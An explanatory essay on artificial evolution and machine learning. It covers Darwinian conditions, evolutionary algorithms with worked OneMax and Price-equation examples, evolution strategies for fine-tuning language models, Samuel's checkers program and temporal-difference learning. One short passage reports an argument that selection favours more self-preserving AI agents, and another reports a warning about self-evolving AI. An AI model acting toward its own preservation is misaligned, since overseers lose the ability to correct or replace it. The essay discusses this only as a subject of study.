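# Artificial evolution, machines that learn and copy themselves, and the prospect of successor minds

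## Evolution and learning as two ways a machine can improve

Artificial evolution improves computer programs over generations. The programs vary, and those that do better supply the next generation. Machine learning improves a single program, which adjusts itself according to its results. In both cases people set up the process without specifying every detail of the finished program, so it can contain solutions that its makers never thought of and sometimes cannot explain. This raises the question of whether a machine that nobody designed in detail could surpass the people who made it.

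Taylor and Dorin, in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, trace the question to the years just after Darwin published *The Origin of Species* in 1859. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, struck by how much faster machines were developing than animals or plants, wrote to a New Zealand newspaper that humans "are ourselves creating our own successors". Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a founder of neoclassical economics, described to a Cambridge debating society an imaginary machine that could both learn and reproduce. Its brain consisted of wheels joined by bands, and a band tightened whenever its two wheels turned together, so the machine came to associate one thing with another. Marshall added that it might build others like itself, with slight accidental differences, and that those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and run longest. He thought natural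 selection would then apply to machines because it involves "only purely mechanical agencies".

### Variation, heredity and selection

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) summarized Darwin's theory in three principles, and biologists still commonly cite this summary. Lewontin later restated the principles more plainly, and Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, works mainly from the later version: individuals in a population differ (variation), offspring resemble their parents (heredity), and different variants leave different numbers of offspring (selection). The 1970 wording required parents to pass on fitness itself, meaning success in leaving offspring. Godfrey-Smith shows why that is too strong. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring in one generation, but height makes no difference to reproduction in the next. The population still becomes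 taller, because the offspring inherit their parents' height even though they don't inherit the reproductive advantage.

These principles don't require genes or even life. Lewontin stressed that they specify no mechanism of inheritance, and his most telling example is an experiment in a test tube. Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying errors produced mutants. When the mixture also contained a chemical that hinders copying, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes; without the chemical, both doubled every minute. With the chemical present, a mutant that started as one molecule in a thousand would become the majority after about 39 minutes, provided the ingredients lasted. The mutant had an advantage only in that environment, and fitness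 in general depends on the environment in the same way.

Computing also borrows the terms genotype and phenotype from biology. The genotype is the inherited description, and the phenotype is the structure or behaviour it produces. Bäck, Hammel and Schwefel (1997), in *Evolutionary Computation*, give the example of a chemical plant whose pumps, heaters and coolers need good settings. The working settings are the phenotype, and a string of ones and zeros that encodes them can serve as the genotype. Mutation alters the string, and selection depends on how well the plant runs. People usually write the rule that scores each candidate in such a system, for instance by energy consumption. This rule is called the fitness function.

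### Machines that learn

In *God and Golem, Inc* (1964), the mathematician Norbert Wiener gives a definition of learning that suits machines. He describes a system that transforms incoming messages into outgoing ones by some method. The system learns if that method changes in a way that tends to raise some measure of its performance.

Wiener's example is a program that plays a board game. It scores every legal move by adding up several considerations, such as command of the board, mobility and number of pieces, each with its own weight. Suppose the weights are 9, 4 and 4. If they never change, a trick that beats the program once will beat it every time. A learning program keeps a record of its games and uses the outcomes to reassess the weights, perhaps changing them to 10, 3 and 2, so it gradually becomes a different machine. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s learned from its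 own play and for a while beat him rather consistently, although he was no expert. Wiener added that this kind of learning requires a clear test of success. No player could learn a winning policy for the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, because the Queen keeps changing the rules.

Modern systems have far more weights to adjust. A neural network is a large formula built from layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on a result; it might take in the pixels of a photograph and give out the probability that the photograph shows a cat. Gradient descent is the usual way of setting the weights. For each weight *w* the training program calculates how the error *E* would change if *w* rose slightly, and then moves *w* a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

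new *w* = old *w* − η × (∂*E*/∂*w*)

Here η is the step size. If the network has a single weight of 1 and should turn an input of 2 into an output of 6, its squared error is 16. One step with η = 0.05 moves the weight to 1.8, and the error falls to 5.76. Repeated steps bring the weight towards 3, the correct value.

Gradient descent in this form needs a correct answer to compare with. Reinforcement learning can work without one. The system tries actions, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that earned a reward, such as a win in a game. Alan Turing (1950) described the principle early, in a paper on whether machines can think. His machine would be less likely to repeat whatever came shortly before a punishment signal and more likely to repeat whatever came before a reward, and he noted that this did not presuppose any feelings in the machine. He also saw that each reward or punishment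 gives a pupil very little information, so he wanted a separate channel for instructions.

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word (or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. After "the capital of France is" it should give "Paris" a high probability, and the same ability lets it write prose and program code. A scaffold is the ordinary code, tools and written instructions around a language model that turn it into an agent that can carry out tasks. A simple scaffold sends the model a bug report, runs the code the model writes in reply, and returns any error messages until the tests pass.

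### Learning by the individual and by the race

Wiener compared learning with reproduction. An individual learns during its own life, he wrote, and "the race learns even as the individual does". He used "race" in its older sense of a species or line of descent, which learns through natural selection.

Wiener argued that machines could take part in this too, because one machine can produce another in its "operative image", meaning a copy that does the same job whatever it looks like. (John von Neumann had worked out a self-reproducing automaton on different principles.) Wiener's method feeds random electrical noise to an unknown device, or black box, and to a second device assembled from standard components. Comparing their outputs shows how much of each component the copy needs, and these measurements can set the copy's dials without a person's help. Copying is never quite exact, so the copies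 vary, and each copy can serve as the original for the next, so errors can be inherited. But nothing in the scheme makes one variant leave more copies than another. Wiener offered it as proof that such reproduction is possible and did not claim that living things work this way.

How close is the parallel between the two kinds of learning? Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, give a model that makes the difference exact. Each individual chooses between two actions, taking action *a* with an inherited probability *f*. In each generation the environment favours *a* with probability *p* and the other action otherwise. Those that chose correctly leave *m* offspring, and the rest leave none. The expected logarithm of a lineage's growth is then

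log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*)

This is highest when *f* equals *p*. A lineage in which everyone always takes the likelier action dies out the first time the environment turns the other way. Any other value of *f* costs the lineage

*p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

in expected growth per generation. With *p* at 0.7, a lineage that chooses evenly (*f* = 0.5) loses about 0.08, or roughly 8 per cent of its growth.

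If this lineage competes with a rare one whose *f* is already 0.7, selection alone raises the population's average from 0.5 towards 0.7 as the rare lineage takes over, even though no individual ever changes its behaviour. By the formula, the rare lineage typically needs about 84 generations to go from one in a thousand to half the population, and about 168 if it starts at one in a million. If no individual has the better behaviour, selection cannot spread it until a mutation produces it. A learner can change its own *f* without waiting for a mutation. So Wiener's phrase accurately describes the population's average, even when no member of the population learns anything.

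### Telling the processes apart

People often use "evolve" loosely for any machine that improves, so the word covers at least four processes. Learning changes a single system in response to its own results. Copying makes more systems of the same kind, without necessarily improving them. Evolution requires copies that differ, pass on their differences and leave unequal numbers of descendants. In redesign, engineers work out why a machine falls short and change it.

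Redesign and evolution are the hardest pair to tell apart. Godfrey-Smith argues that evolution does not require blind mutation, so something an engineer modifies can still be evolving. Selection can act on variation that is directed, even towards what is useful, though it then explains less of the result. He also does not treat the distinction between natural and artificial selection as important for biological theory. The useful question is therefore how much of an improvement came from foresight and how much from selection among variants.

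A computer virus is the simplest case. It is code that writes itself into other files or machines when it runs. An ordinary virus makes identical copies, so it copies without learning or evolving. Some viruses wrap each copy in a newly scrambled layer of code to get past antivirus scanners. This resembles mutation, but heredity is missing. Godfrey-Smith's test for heredity is whether parent and offspring are more alike than individuals picked at random, and a parent's scrambled layer has no bearing on its offspring's. People who write viruses take strains that work, modify them and release the results, while antivirus companies eliminate the strains they recognise. A family of viruses therefore meets all three conditions if its writers are counted as part of the system.

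A chess program that learns by self-play plays both sides of many games and shifts its weights towards the choices that led to wins. Some versions also play the newly tuned program against the previous one and keep the winner, which is selection in a population of two. The program can still improve without this match because the results of its games determine which way the weights move, whereas a population that varies at random stops improving without selection.

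Each version of a commercial AI model learns while the company trains it. Between versions, the model changes mostly through redesign, as engineers alter the network, the data and the rewards, but a new version can also inherit its predecessor's code, data or weights. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) treats AI development as evolution on the grounds that AI agents differ, new ones build on previous ones, and those that are more accurate, cheaper or more self-preserving are more likely to replace the others.

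The best measurements come from a different population, the models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models and others adapt them by further training (fine-tuning). Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) examined 1.86 million of these models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. Models in the same family resembled one another, but two "siblings" adapted from the same parent tended to be more alike than parent and child. Random mutation should produce the opposite pattern, because siblings that drift from their parent independently would end up further from each other than from the parent. The finding suggests that developers change different copies in the same direction. This is good evidence of heredity with directed variation, but the family tree of a company that releases one flagship model after another has far fewer branches, which leaves few variants for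 selection to act on unless one counts the trial versions the company discards.

Control over copying also matters. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes a "breeder" scenario, in which humans impose the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment. Commercial models are much closer to the breeder scenario. The researchers warn that AI that can itself undergo Darwinian evolution may soon emerge, and they think debates on AI safety have underrated this possibility. According to a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they think this evolution could be fast because such systems could pass on what they had acquired and improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations. The same machine would then combine learning, copying, evolution and redesign.

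### Origins

Turing had already combined evolution and learning in 1950. He estimated that programming an adult mind would take about sixty programmers fifty years, so he proposed writing a "child machine" and educating it. Since nobody would find a good child machine at the first attempt, the experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in it to mutation, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He hoped this process would be quicker than evolution, because an experimenter who traced a weakness to its cause could probably think of a change to fix it. Although the teacher would often remain "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", Turing hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields.

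Working methods followed in the next two decades. Altenberg (2016), in *Evolutionary Computation*, dates evolutionary programming to Lawrence Fogel in 1964 and evolution strategies to Ingo Rechenberg in 1964 and Hans-Paul Schwefel in 1965. Fogel was pursuing artificial intelligence and evolved simple machines that predicted the next symbol in a sequence, while Rechenberg and Schwefel were looking for good settings for engineering experiments. John Holland's genetic algorithms, which work on strings of bits, began as a general model of adaptation. According to Bäck and colleagues, the groups remained isolated from one another until the early 1990s, although their programs shared a basic loop of varying a population, scoring the results, and selecting the members that go on to the next round.

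## How an evolutionary algorithm works

The early research groups shared a loop that starts with a population of candidate solutions, usually random. The program scores every candidate with the fitness function and picks parents by a rule that favours high scores. It combines pieces of two parents into a child (recombination, or crossover), makes small random changes to the child (mutation), and then decides which of the old and new candidates to keep (replacement). The candidates it keeps form the next generation, and the program returns to the scoring step.

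The programmer chooses how each step works. In fitness-proportional selection, a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is its share of the population's total score. In tournament selection, the program draws a few candidates at random and picks the best as a parent. During replacement, the program can discard every parent or keep the best few unchanged so that the top score never falls.

Strong selection brings quick progress, but it soon fills the population with near-copies of one candidate. In *Heuristically Adaptive Diffusion-Model Evolutionary Strategy*, Hartl, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example with a fitness function whose two peaks alternated as the higher one. They ran CMA-ES, a widely used algorithm that learns from its successes which directions to search, with a population of 256. Most of the population gathered around one peak and stayed there when the other became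 higher.

### One generation by hand

In a test problem called OneMax, a string's fitness is the number of ones it contains. The four six-bit strings A = 110100, B = 011000, C = 000100 and D = 101110 score 3, 2, 1 and 4, with a mean of 2.5. Under fitness-proportional selection, their chances of being picked as a parent in each draw are 30, 20, 10 and 40 per cent. In this example, the random draws pair D with A and then D with B, so C leaves no offspring.

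For recombination, the program cuts both parents at the same place and swaps the ends. D and A, cut after the second bit, give 111110 and 100100. D and B, cut after the third, give 101000 and 011110. Mutation then flips one bit, turning 011110 into 010110. The four children, which score 5, 2, 2 and 3, replace their parents, and the mean score is now 3.

The population geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that splits such a change into two parts. Let *z* be a parent's score, *w* its number of offspring, and Δ*z* the difference between its offspring's mean score and its own. A bar marks a mean over the parents, and so does E:

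Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w* × Δ*z*)/*w̄*

The covariance measures the effect of selection, which is how much more offspring higher-scoring parents left. The other term measures how much offspring differ from their parents. Each child here has two parents, so it counts as half an offspring for each.

| Parent | Score *z* | Offspring *w* | Mean score of offspring | Δ*z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
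| A | 3 | 1 | 3.5 | +0.5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| C | 1 | 0 | none | none |
| D | 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The mean of *w* is 1. The covariance is the mean of *w* × *z* minus the product of the two means, or 13/4 − 2.5 = 0.75. The other term is (0.5 + 0.5 − 2)/4 = −0.25. The two terms add up to +0.5, which matches the rise from 2.5 to 3.

The whole loss of 0.25 comes from the single harmful mutation. Recombination moved ones between strings without changing their total, but it produced a child with five ones, more than any parent had. Mutation is still necessary because all four parents have a zero in the last place, and swapping cannot put a one there.

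The draw was also lucky. With fitness-proportional selection, the expected selection term is the variance of the scores divided by their mean, here 1.25/2.5 = 0.5. As the strings become more alike, the variance shrinks and selection has less effect. The Price equation holds for any population, but it cannot predict the next generation unless we already know which individuals will reproduce and how their offspring will turn out.

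### What partial credit is worth

Mathematicians know most about the simplest algorithm of this kind, the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, which has one parent and one child. The child is a copy of the parent in which each of the *n* bits flips with probability 1/*n*, and it replaces the parent if it scores at least as high. *A Tight Runtime Analysis of the (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm on OneMax* (2015) defines the usual measure of running time as the number of fitness evaluations until the algorithm first evaluates an optimal solution.

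On OneMax a short argument gives the cost, and *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) uses a version of it. Suppose *s* zeros remain. The chance that mutation flips one particular zero and leaves every other bit alone is (1/*n*)(1 − 1/*n*)^(*n*−1), which is at least 1/(*en*), where *e* is about 2.718. Any of the *s* zeros will do, so the chance of an improvement is at least *s*/(*en*), and the expected wait is at most *en*/*s*. Adding up the waits as *s* falls from *n* to 1 gives

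*en* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*)

which grows like *en* ln *n*. Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm*, proved that this leading term is exact. For 100 bits it comes to about 1,250 evaluations. The fuller formula in *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) subtracts about 1.89*n* and adds some small terms, which brings the figure down to roughly 1,070. There are 2^100 possible strings, or about 10^30.

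Progress slows towards the end. With 50 zeros left, finding an improvement takes fewer than six evaluations on average, but correcting the last zero takes about 270. The algorithm also wastes effort, since about 37 per cent of children are exact copies of the parent.

The comparison with 2^100 makes the algorithm look more impressive than it is, though. A program that flips each bit in turn and keeps the change if the score rises solves the same problem in 101 evaluations. Both methods need far fewer than 2^100 evaluations because the fitness function gives partial credit for every correct bit, which even a crude method can exploit.

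If the score is instead 1 for the string of all ones and 0 for every other string, each child scores the same as its parent until one happens to be all ones, so the algorithm searches at random. Even a search that never repeated a string would need about 6 × 10^29 evaluations on average, which would take about 20 trillion years at a billion a second. If the same 100 bits were divided into 20 blocks of five, and each block of all ones earned a point, the task would break up into 20 searches among 32 possibilities each. A designer who can find a way to score such intermediate steps has already solved much of the problem.

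A misleading score can slow the search more than a score that gives no guidance. Let the score be the number of zeros, except that the string of all ones gets the highest score. The algorithm climbs to the string of all zeros and can then leave it only by flipping every bit at once, which has a probability of 1/*n*^*n*. Hwang and colleagues cite functions on which the algorithm's expected running time is of order *n*^*n*, far longer than trying all 2^*n* strings one by one. They also cite problems on which an algorithm that uses recombination takes polynomial time, while the (1+1) algorithm takes exponential time.

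### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert and William Macready put this dependence on the problem in its most general form in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). Take a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores, and consider every function *f* that assigns a score to each candidate. Let *a* and *b* be any two search algorithms that never score the same candidate twice, and let *d* be any sequence of *m* scores. Then

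Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *b*)

where both sums run over all the functions *f*, and P is the probability that the algorithm's first *m* evaluations return exactly the sequence *d*. So by any measure that depends only on the scores obtained, all such algorithms do equally well on average over all functions. This includes random search, and even an algorithm that always moves towards lower scores.

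A small case shows why. There are 256 ways to assign scores of 0 or 1 to the eight three-bit strings. If an algorithm finds that 110 scores 1, exactly half of the remaining possible assignments also give 111 a score of 1. The same is true of every other untested string, so a neighbour of a good string is no more likely to score 1 than the rest.

Some search methods can still be better than others on practical problems, and evolution can beat blind guessing, because practical problems are not a fair sample of all functions. People sometimes misread the theorem as ruling this out. Almost every function on 100-bit strings has no description much shorter than a table of 2^100 scores. The problems people want to solve usually have a compact description, and small changes to a solution often change its quality only a little. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed in 2001 that the equality holds for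 a set of problems exactly when the set is closed under permutation, meaning that if it contains a function, it also contains every function that assigns the same scores to the candidates in a different order. OneMax and its reshuffled versions together form such a set, but evolution easily beats guessing on OneMax alone.

The theorem also compares algorithms by how many new candidates they evaluate, not by computing time. The (1+1) algorithm often scores the same string again, so averaged over all functions it does slightly worse than trying each string on a list once. Since the theorem covers any search procedure, including an engineer's, it gives no reason to think that artificial evolution has a limit that human designers don't have.

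### Bit strings, programs and numbers

Holland's genetic algorithms typically work like the example above and rely heavily on recombination. Genetic programming applies the same loop to programs. John Koza, who did most to establish it around 1990, represented each program as a tree. The formula *x* × *x* + 3, for instance, has a plus sign at the root, a branch for *x* × *x* and another for 3. Recombination swaps branches between two trees, so the child is still a program that can run, and the fitness function runs it on test cases. Evolved programs tend to grow long stretches of useless code, and most random edits to a program make it worse. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve instead has a language model propose the edits.

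Evolution strategies work on lists of real numbers, such as the settings of a machine or the weights of a neural network. Mutation adds a small random amount, drawn from a bell curve, to every number. The size of these steps matters a great deal, so Rechenberg proposed, as a rule of thumb, enlarging them if more than a fifth of mutations succeed and shrinking them if fewer do. Later versions let the step size evolve along with the solution.

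Karl Sims, a computer graphics artist and researcher, evolved bodies and brains together in *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994). His creatures were made of jointed blocks in a simulated physical world. The genotype was a graph whose nodes described body parts, and a single node could produce several copies of a part, such as a row of legs. Each node contained a smaller graph describing the artificial neurons that controlled that part. Sims scored creatures on how fast they swam or walked, how high they jumped or how well they followed a light. Scoring by distance travelled gives some credit even to a twitch that moves the body slightly. Populations of around 300, run for 50 to 100 generations, produced paddling, snake-like swimming and several odd but effective ways of walking.

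A fitness function is also easy to satisfy in ways the programmer did not intend. Sims had to stop tall creatures from scoring well on speed by falling over. He also warned that creatures would evolve to exploit any bug in the simulated physics that let energy leak in.

The antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission faced a stricter test because it had to work outside the simulation. *Automated Antenna Design with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Hornby, Globus, Linden and Lohn, 2006) describes its design. In one version of the algorithm, the genotype was a small program whose commands extended a wire or rotated the direction of growth to produce the antenna's shape. The fitness function scored each antenna on its simulated signal strength over the required range of angles and on how well it matched its transmitter. The evolved antennas looked like bent paper clips. In tests of an early design,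 a pair of them reached 93 per cent efficiency, compared with 38 per cent for a pair of conventional antennas. When the planned orbit changed, the team evolved a new design in about a month. Three small satellites carried it into space in March 2006, making it the first evolved hardware to fly there. People still supplied the requirements, the simulator and the building commands.

### How random perturbations estimate a gradient

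Evolution strategies for neural networks now keep one set of weights instead of a population of survivors. They test many random variations of those weights and move the weights towards the variations that scored well. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) sets out the derivation.

Let *f*(*x*) be the score of a network with weights *x*. The method maximises the average score of a cloud of networks around the current weights *μ*:

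*J*(*μ*) = E[*f*(*μ* + *σv*)]

Here *v* is a list of random numbers from a standard bell curve, one for each weight, and *σ* sets the width of the cloud. This average is an integral of *f*(*x*) × *p*(*x*), where *p* is the density of the cloud. Only *p* depends on *μ*, and its derivative with respect to *μ* is *p*(*x*) × (*x* − *μ*)/*σ*². Since *x* − *μ* equals *σv*, the gradient is

∇*J*(*μ*) = (1/*σ*) × E[*v* × *f*(*μ* + *σv*)]

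The program estimates this by drawing *N* perturbations, multiplying each by its score and taking the average. It then moves *μ* a small step in that direction. In practice, it usually first subtracts the population's mean score from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, so that only relative scores count.

The one-weight network from the previous section provides a simple check of the estimate. Its weight is 1, and it should turn an input of 2 into 6. The score is minus the squared error, and the two perturbations are *v* = 1 and *v* = −1, with *σ* = 0.1. The perturbed weights, 1.1 and 0.9, score −14.44 and −17.64. The estimate is (−14.44 + 17.64)/(2 × 0.1) = 16, which equals the slope given by calculus.

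This procedure never differentiates the score. The average *J* is smooth even if *f* jumps, as it does when an answer is either right or wrong, so the method works where an exact gradient doesn't exist or is hard to obtain. It suits networks with whole-number weights, systems that include ordinary program code, and long tasks with a single reward at the end. It also saves memory, because the computer doesn't have to store the intermediate results needed to calculate a gradient. Machines working in parallel only have to exchange scores.

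When an exact gradient is available, however, evolution strategies are usually much less efficient than methods that use it. One forward and one backward pass through a network give the slope for every weight, while testing one perturbed copy gives a single number. With *d* weights, a perturbation moves about one unit along the useful direction and about √*d* units in directions that don't matter. Averaging *N* perturbations reduces the useless part only to √(*d*/*N*), so it takes about as many perturbations as weights to make the two parts equal. *Hyper-ES* (2026) notes that in a model with billions of weights, practically every perturbation lies at nearly 90 degrees to the direction that helps. Training therefore tends to need more steps, although each step uses fewer resources, according to *On Adaptivity in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026).

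### Evolution strategies on large language models

For these reasons, most researchers assumed that evolution strategies could not train large language models directly. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* that they could fine-tune every weight in models with up to 8 billion weights, using a population of only 30 perturbations. Earlier work had used thousands on far smaller networks. To save memory, their program stores only the random seed of each perturbation and regenerates the noise from it when needed.

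Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. From 100, 50, 6 and 3, for example, it can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared evolution strategies with two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. GRPO samples several answers to a question and makes the model more likely to give those that score above the group's average. With the same number of training evaluations, evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points across seven models, compared with 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO. On a 3-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family, evolution strategies raised accuracy from 10.0 to 60.5 per cent, while the better GRPO run reached 32.5 per cent.

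Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same implementation of evolution strategies and got a different ranking. Across two models and four tasks, GRPO came out ahead in seven of eight comparisons. The two studies share two models on Countdown:

| Model | Study | Evolution strategy | Best GRPO run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
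| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

On the Llama model, the studies report nearly the same results for evolution strategies and differ almost entirely on how well GRPO does. Qiu and colleagues tuned their baselines separately for each model. But GRPO scored 15 per cent in one laboratory and 56 in another, which makes it an unreliable baseline, and much of the large advantage for evolution strategies in the original study probably came from a weak GRPO result. It is safer to conclude that evolution strategies come close to standard reinforcement learning on such tasks, which would still have surprised most researchers a few years earlier.

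Abdi and colleagues also found that as they trained the Qwen model on Countdown with evolution strategies, its accuracy on an older test of common sense kept falling. The decline continued after Countdown performance had levelled off and reached about 10 per cent. GRPO caused no such decline. After 500 steps, evolution strategies had moved the weights about a thousand times further than GRPO had. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, dispute that this movement causes forgetting. In their experiments, only the largest changes, a small share of the total, affected performance, and other abilities mostly survived under suitable settings. They attribute the forgetting to overfitting to small training sets, which is plausible because Abdi and colleagues trained on 200 examples per task.

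Ba and colleagues also found that, with computing effort matched, evolution strategies did better than GRPO when a model had 16 or 32 attempts at a problem and needed only one correct answer, though GRPO improved single answers more. In 15 of 18 comparisons, training with GRPO on school mathematics left models worse than before at both 16 and 32 attempts. GRPO seems to concentrate a model on fewer ways of solving a problem.

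Sarkar and colleagues instead made very large populations practical. Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices, and their method, EGGROLL, builds each matrix of random changes by multiplying one random column by one random row. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix then needs 8,192 random numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Averaging many such perturbations still gives an update that can change the matrix in every direction. At large population sizes, training ran about a hundred times faster than with ordinary evolution strategies. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that under a simplified model the shortcut adds only 0.098 per cent to the sampling variance at a width of 4,096. Their variant, which needs one evaluation per perturbation instead of two, improved on EGGROLL in eleven of fourteen settings in the same running time.

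With EGGROLL, a 1.5-billion-weight model reached 35 per cent on Countdown, against 23 for GRPO on the same hardware in the same time. A 14-billion-weight model rose from 13 to 30 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, but GRPO needed too much memory to be run for comparison. Both were RWKV models, whose fixed memory use leaves room to run many copies at once. On the more common transformer design, EGGROLL only matched GRPO.

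Sarkar and colleagues also trained a small language model from scratch, using only 8-bit whole numbers. With a population of 1,048,576, the model predicted text slightly better than a transformer of similar size trained by plain gradient descent (3.40 bits per byte against 3.58, where lower is better), but training took around 180 times as many GPU-hours. A population of two did far worse, so small populations do not work as well for training from scratch as they do for fine-tuning.

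*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why 30 perturbations suffice for fine-tuning. The team, from the same laboratory as several of the original study's researchers, tracked a 7-billion-weight model as it learned small Sudoku puzzles and Countdown. For much of the training, all 30 perturbed copies scored worse than their parent, yet the parent kept improving. Almost any random change of that size harms a trained model, and by a similar amount, but copies whose changes happen to point partly in a useful direction lose slightly less. The weighted average keeps the useful part these changes share, while much of the rest cancels out. The researchers estimate that each step still moves the model about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit of progress. This does surprisingly little harm, and using more than about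 30 copies added little to the gain per step.

Dailey and colleagues also tried moving the parent a short way towards the single best copy, which is closer to ordinary selection. The model improved, but clearly less than with the weighted average. The weighted-average method descends from Rechenberg's evolution strategies, but it retains little of evolution in Lewontin's sense, because none of the 30 copies survives to reproduce. The next parent is the old one with a small correction based on all 30 scores.

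## How machines learn from experience, and how learning and evolution combine

Selection compares candidates with one another, but a program that learns on its own has no rivals and often gets no feedback until long after its decisions. The result of a checkers game, for example, doesn't show which of about 34 moves led to it. Arthur Samuel of IBM worked on this problem in his spare time, and his *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes the first full example of a program that learned a game from experience.

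### Samuel's checkers program

The program chose moves by looking ahead. It listed its own legal moves, the replies to each, and so on, normally three moves ahead but further if a capture was pending. It scored the final positions and worked backwards, assuming it would pick the highest score on its own turns and the opponent would pick the lowest. Suppose one move leads to a position worth +7 or −20, depending on the reply, and another to +3 or −5. The program scores the moves at −20 and −5 and plays the second.

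Each score was a weighted sum, or polynomial. One term, the advantage in pieces, had a fixed weight because it defined the task. If the sign of that weight had been reversed, the program would have learned to lose. Another 16 terms measured things such as mobility. The program drew them from a list of 38 and regularly replaced the least useful.

In one kind of learning, the program simply memorised positions from its games and the scores it had calculated for them by looking ahead. When a later search three moves deep reached a stored position, its score already covered three further moves, so the search in effect looked six moves ahead. Samuel also reduced scores slightly for each move of delay. Otherwise a program with two kings against one would score every path as a win and might never take the direct one. With about 53,000 stored positions, the program played good openings and recognised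 most winning and losing endings, but Samuel estimated that it would need at least twenty times as many to improve its middle game substantially.

The other kind of learning changed the weights. Samuel ran the program as two players. Alpha adjusted its weights during a game, while Beta kept its weights fixed. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. After three failures, the program set Alpha's largest adjustable weight to zero to move it away from weights that had stopped improving.

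These matches could show that a set of weights was good, but not which weights to change. To work that out, Alpha compared its earlier score for a position with the score it obtained a move later by looking ahead. Samuel called the difference delta. If the earlier score was 10 and the later one 16, delta was +6, which suggested that the terms in the position's favour deserved more weight and the terms against it less. The program thus trained a quick estimate to match a slower, better one. Samuel noticed that matching was not enough, because a score that only counted the squares on the board would always match itself while measuring nothing. The fixed piece term prevented this.

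In the first 28 test games Alpha won 16 and lost 12, and its learning was erratic. After several corrections it won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. The two series aren't strictly comparable, because Beta adopted Alpha's weights less often in the second, partly through a programming error. Samuel judged the program a better-than-average player, though after 28 games it could not win with two kings against one in a double corner. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, his work, including a famous game against Robert Nealey, left the false impression that checkers was solved, and researchers largely ignored the game for over 25 years. Samuel wrote in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that the program still could not outplay checker masters.

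### Temporal-difference learning and self-play

Richard Sutton turned the idea behind delta into a general method, temporal-difference learning, in 1988. Let *V*(*s*) be the program's estimate of the total reward still to come from situation *s*. After a move leads to situation *s*′ and earns a reward *r*, the program makes the update

new *V*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) + α × [*r* + γ × *V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)]

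Here α is the step size, and γ, which is at most 1, reduces the value of later rewards. Suppose that a win is worth 1, γ is 1 and α is 0.1. A program estimates its chance of winning at 0.5, makes a move, and now estimates it at 0.7. There is no reward yet, so the error in brackets is 0.2 and the first estimate rises to 0.52. If the program then wins at once, the later estimate rises from 0.7 to 0.73. The next time the program passes through both positions, the first estimate rises to 0.541. Over repeated games, the win affects the estimates for earlier and earlier positions. The reward also removes Samuel's flaw, because an estimate that never changes will not match the results.

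Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, credit temporal-difference learning with superhuman play in backgammon. Silver had earlier led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, which appeared in 2017 and learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A lookahead search uses these to explore promising lines, and usually finds better move probabilities than the network's own. Training moves the network's probabilities towards those of the search, and its estimate towards the actual result of the game. The improved network then makes the next search better. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the time, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors.

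AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, used a contest like the one between Alpha and Beta, in which a new network had to win 55 per cent of its games against the best earlier network to replace it. AlphaZero updated a single network continually without this contest and still improved.

### The case for learning from experience

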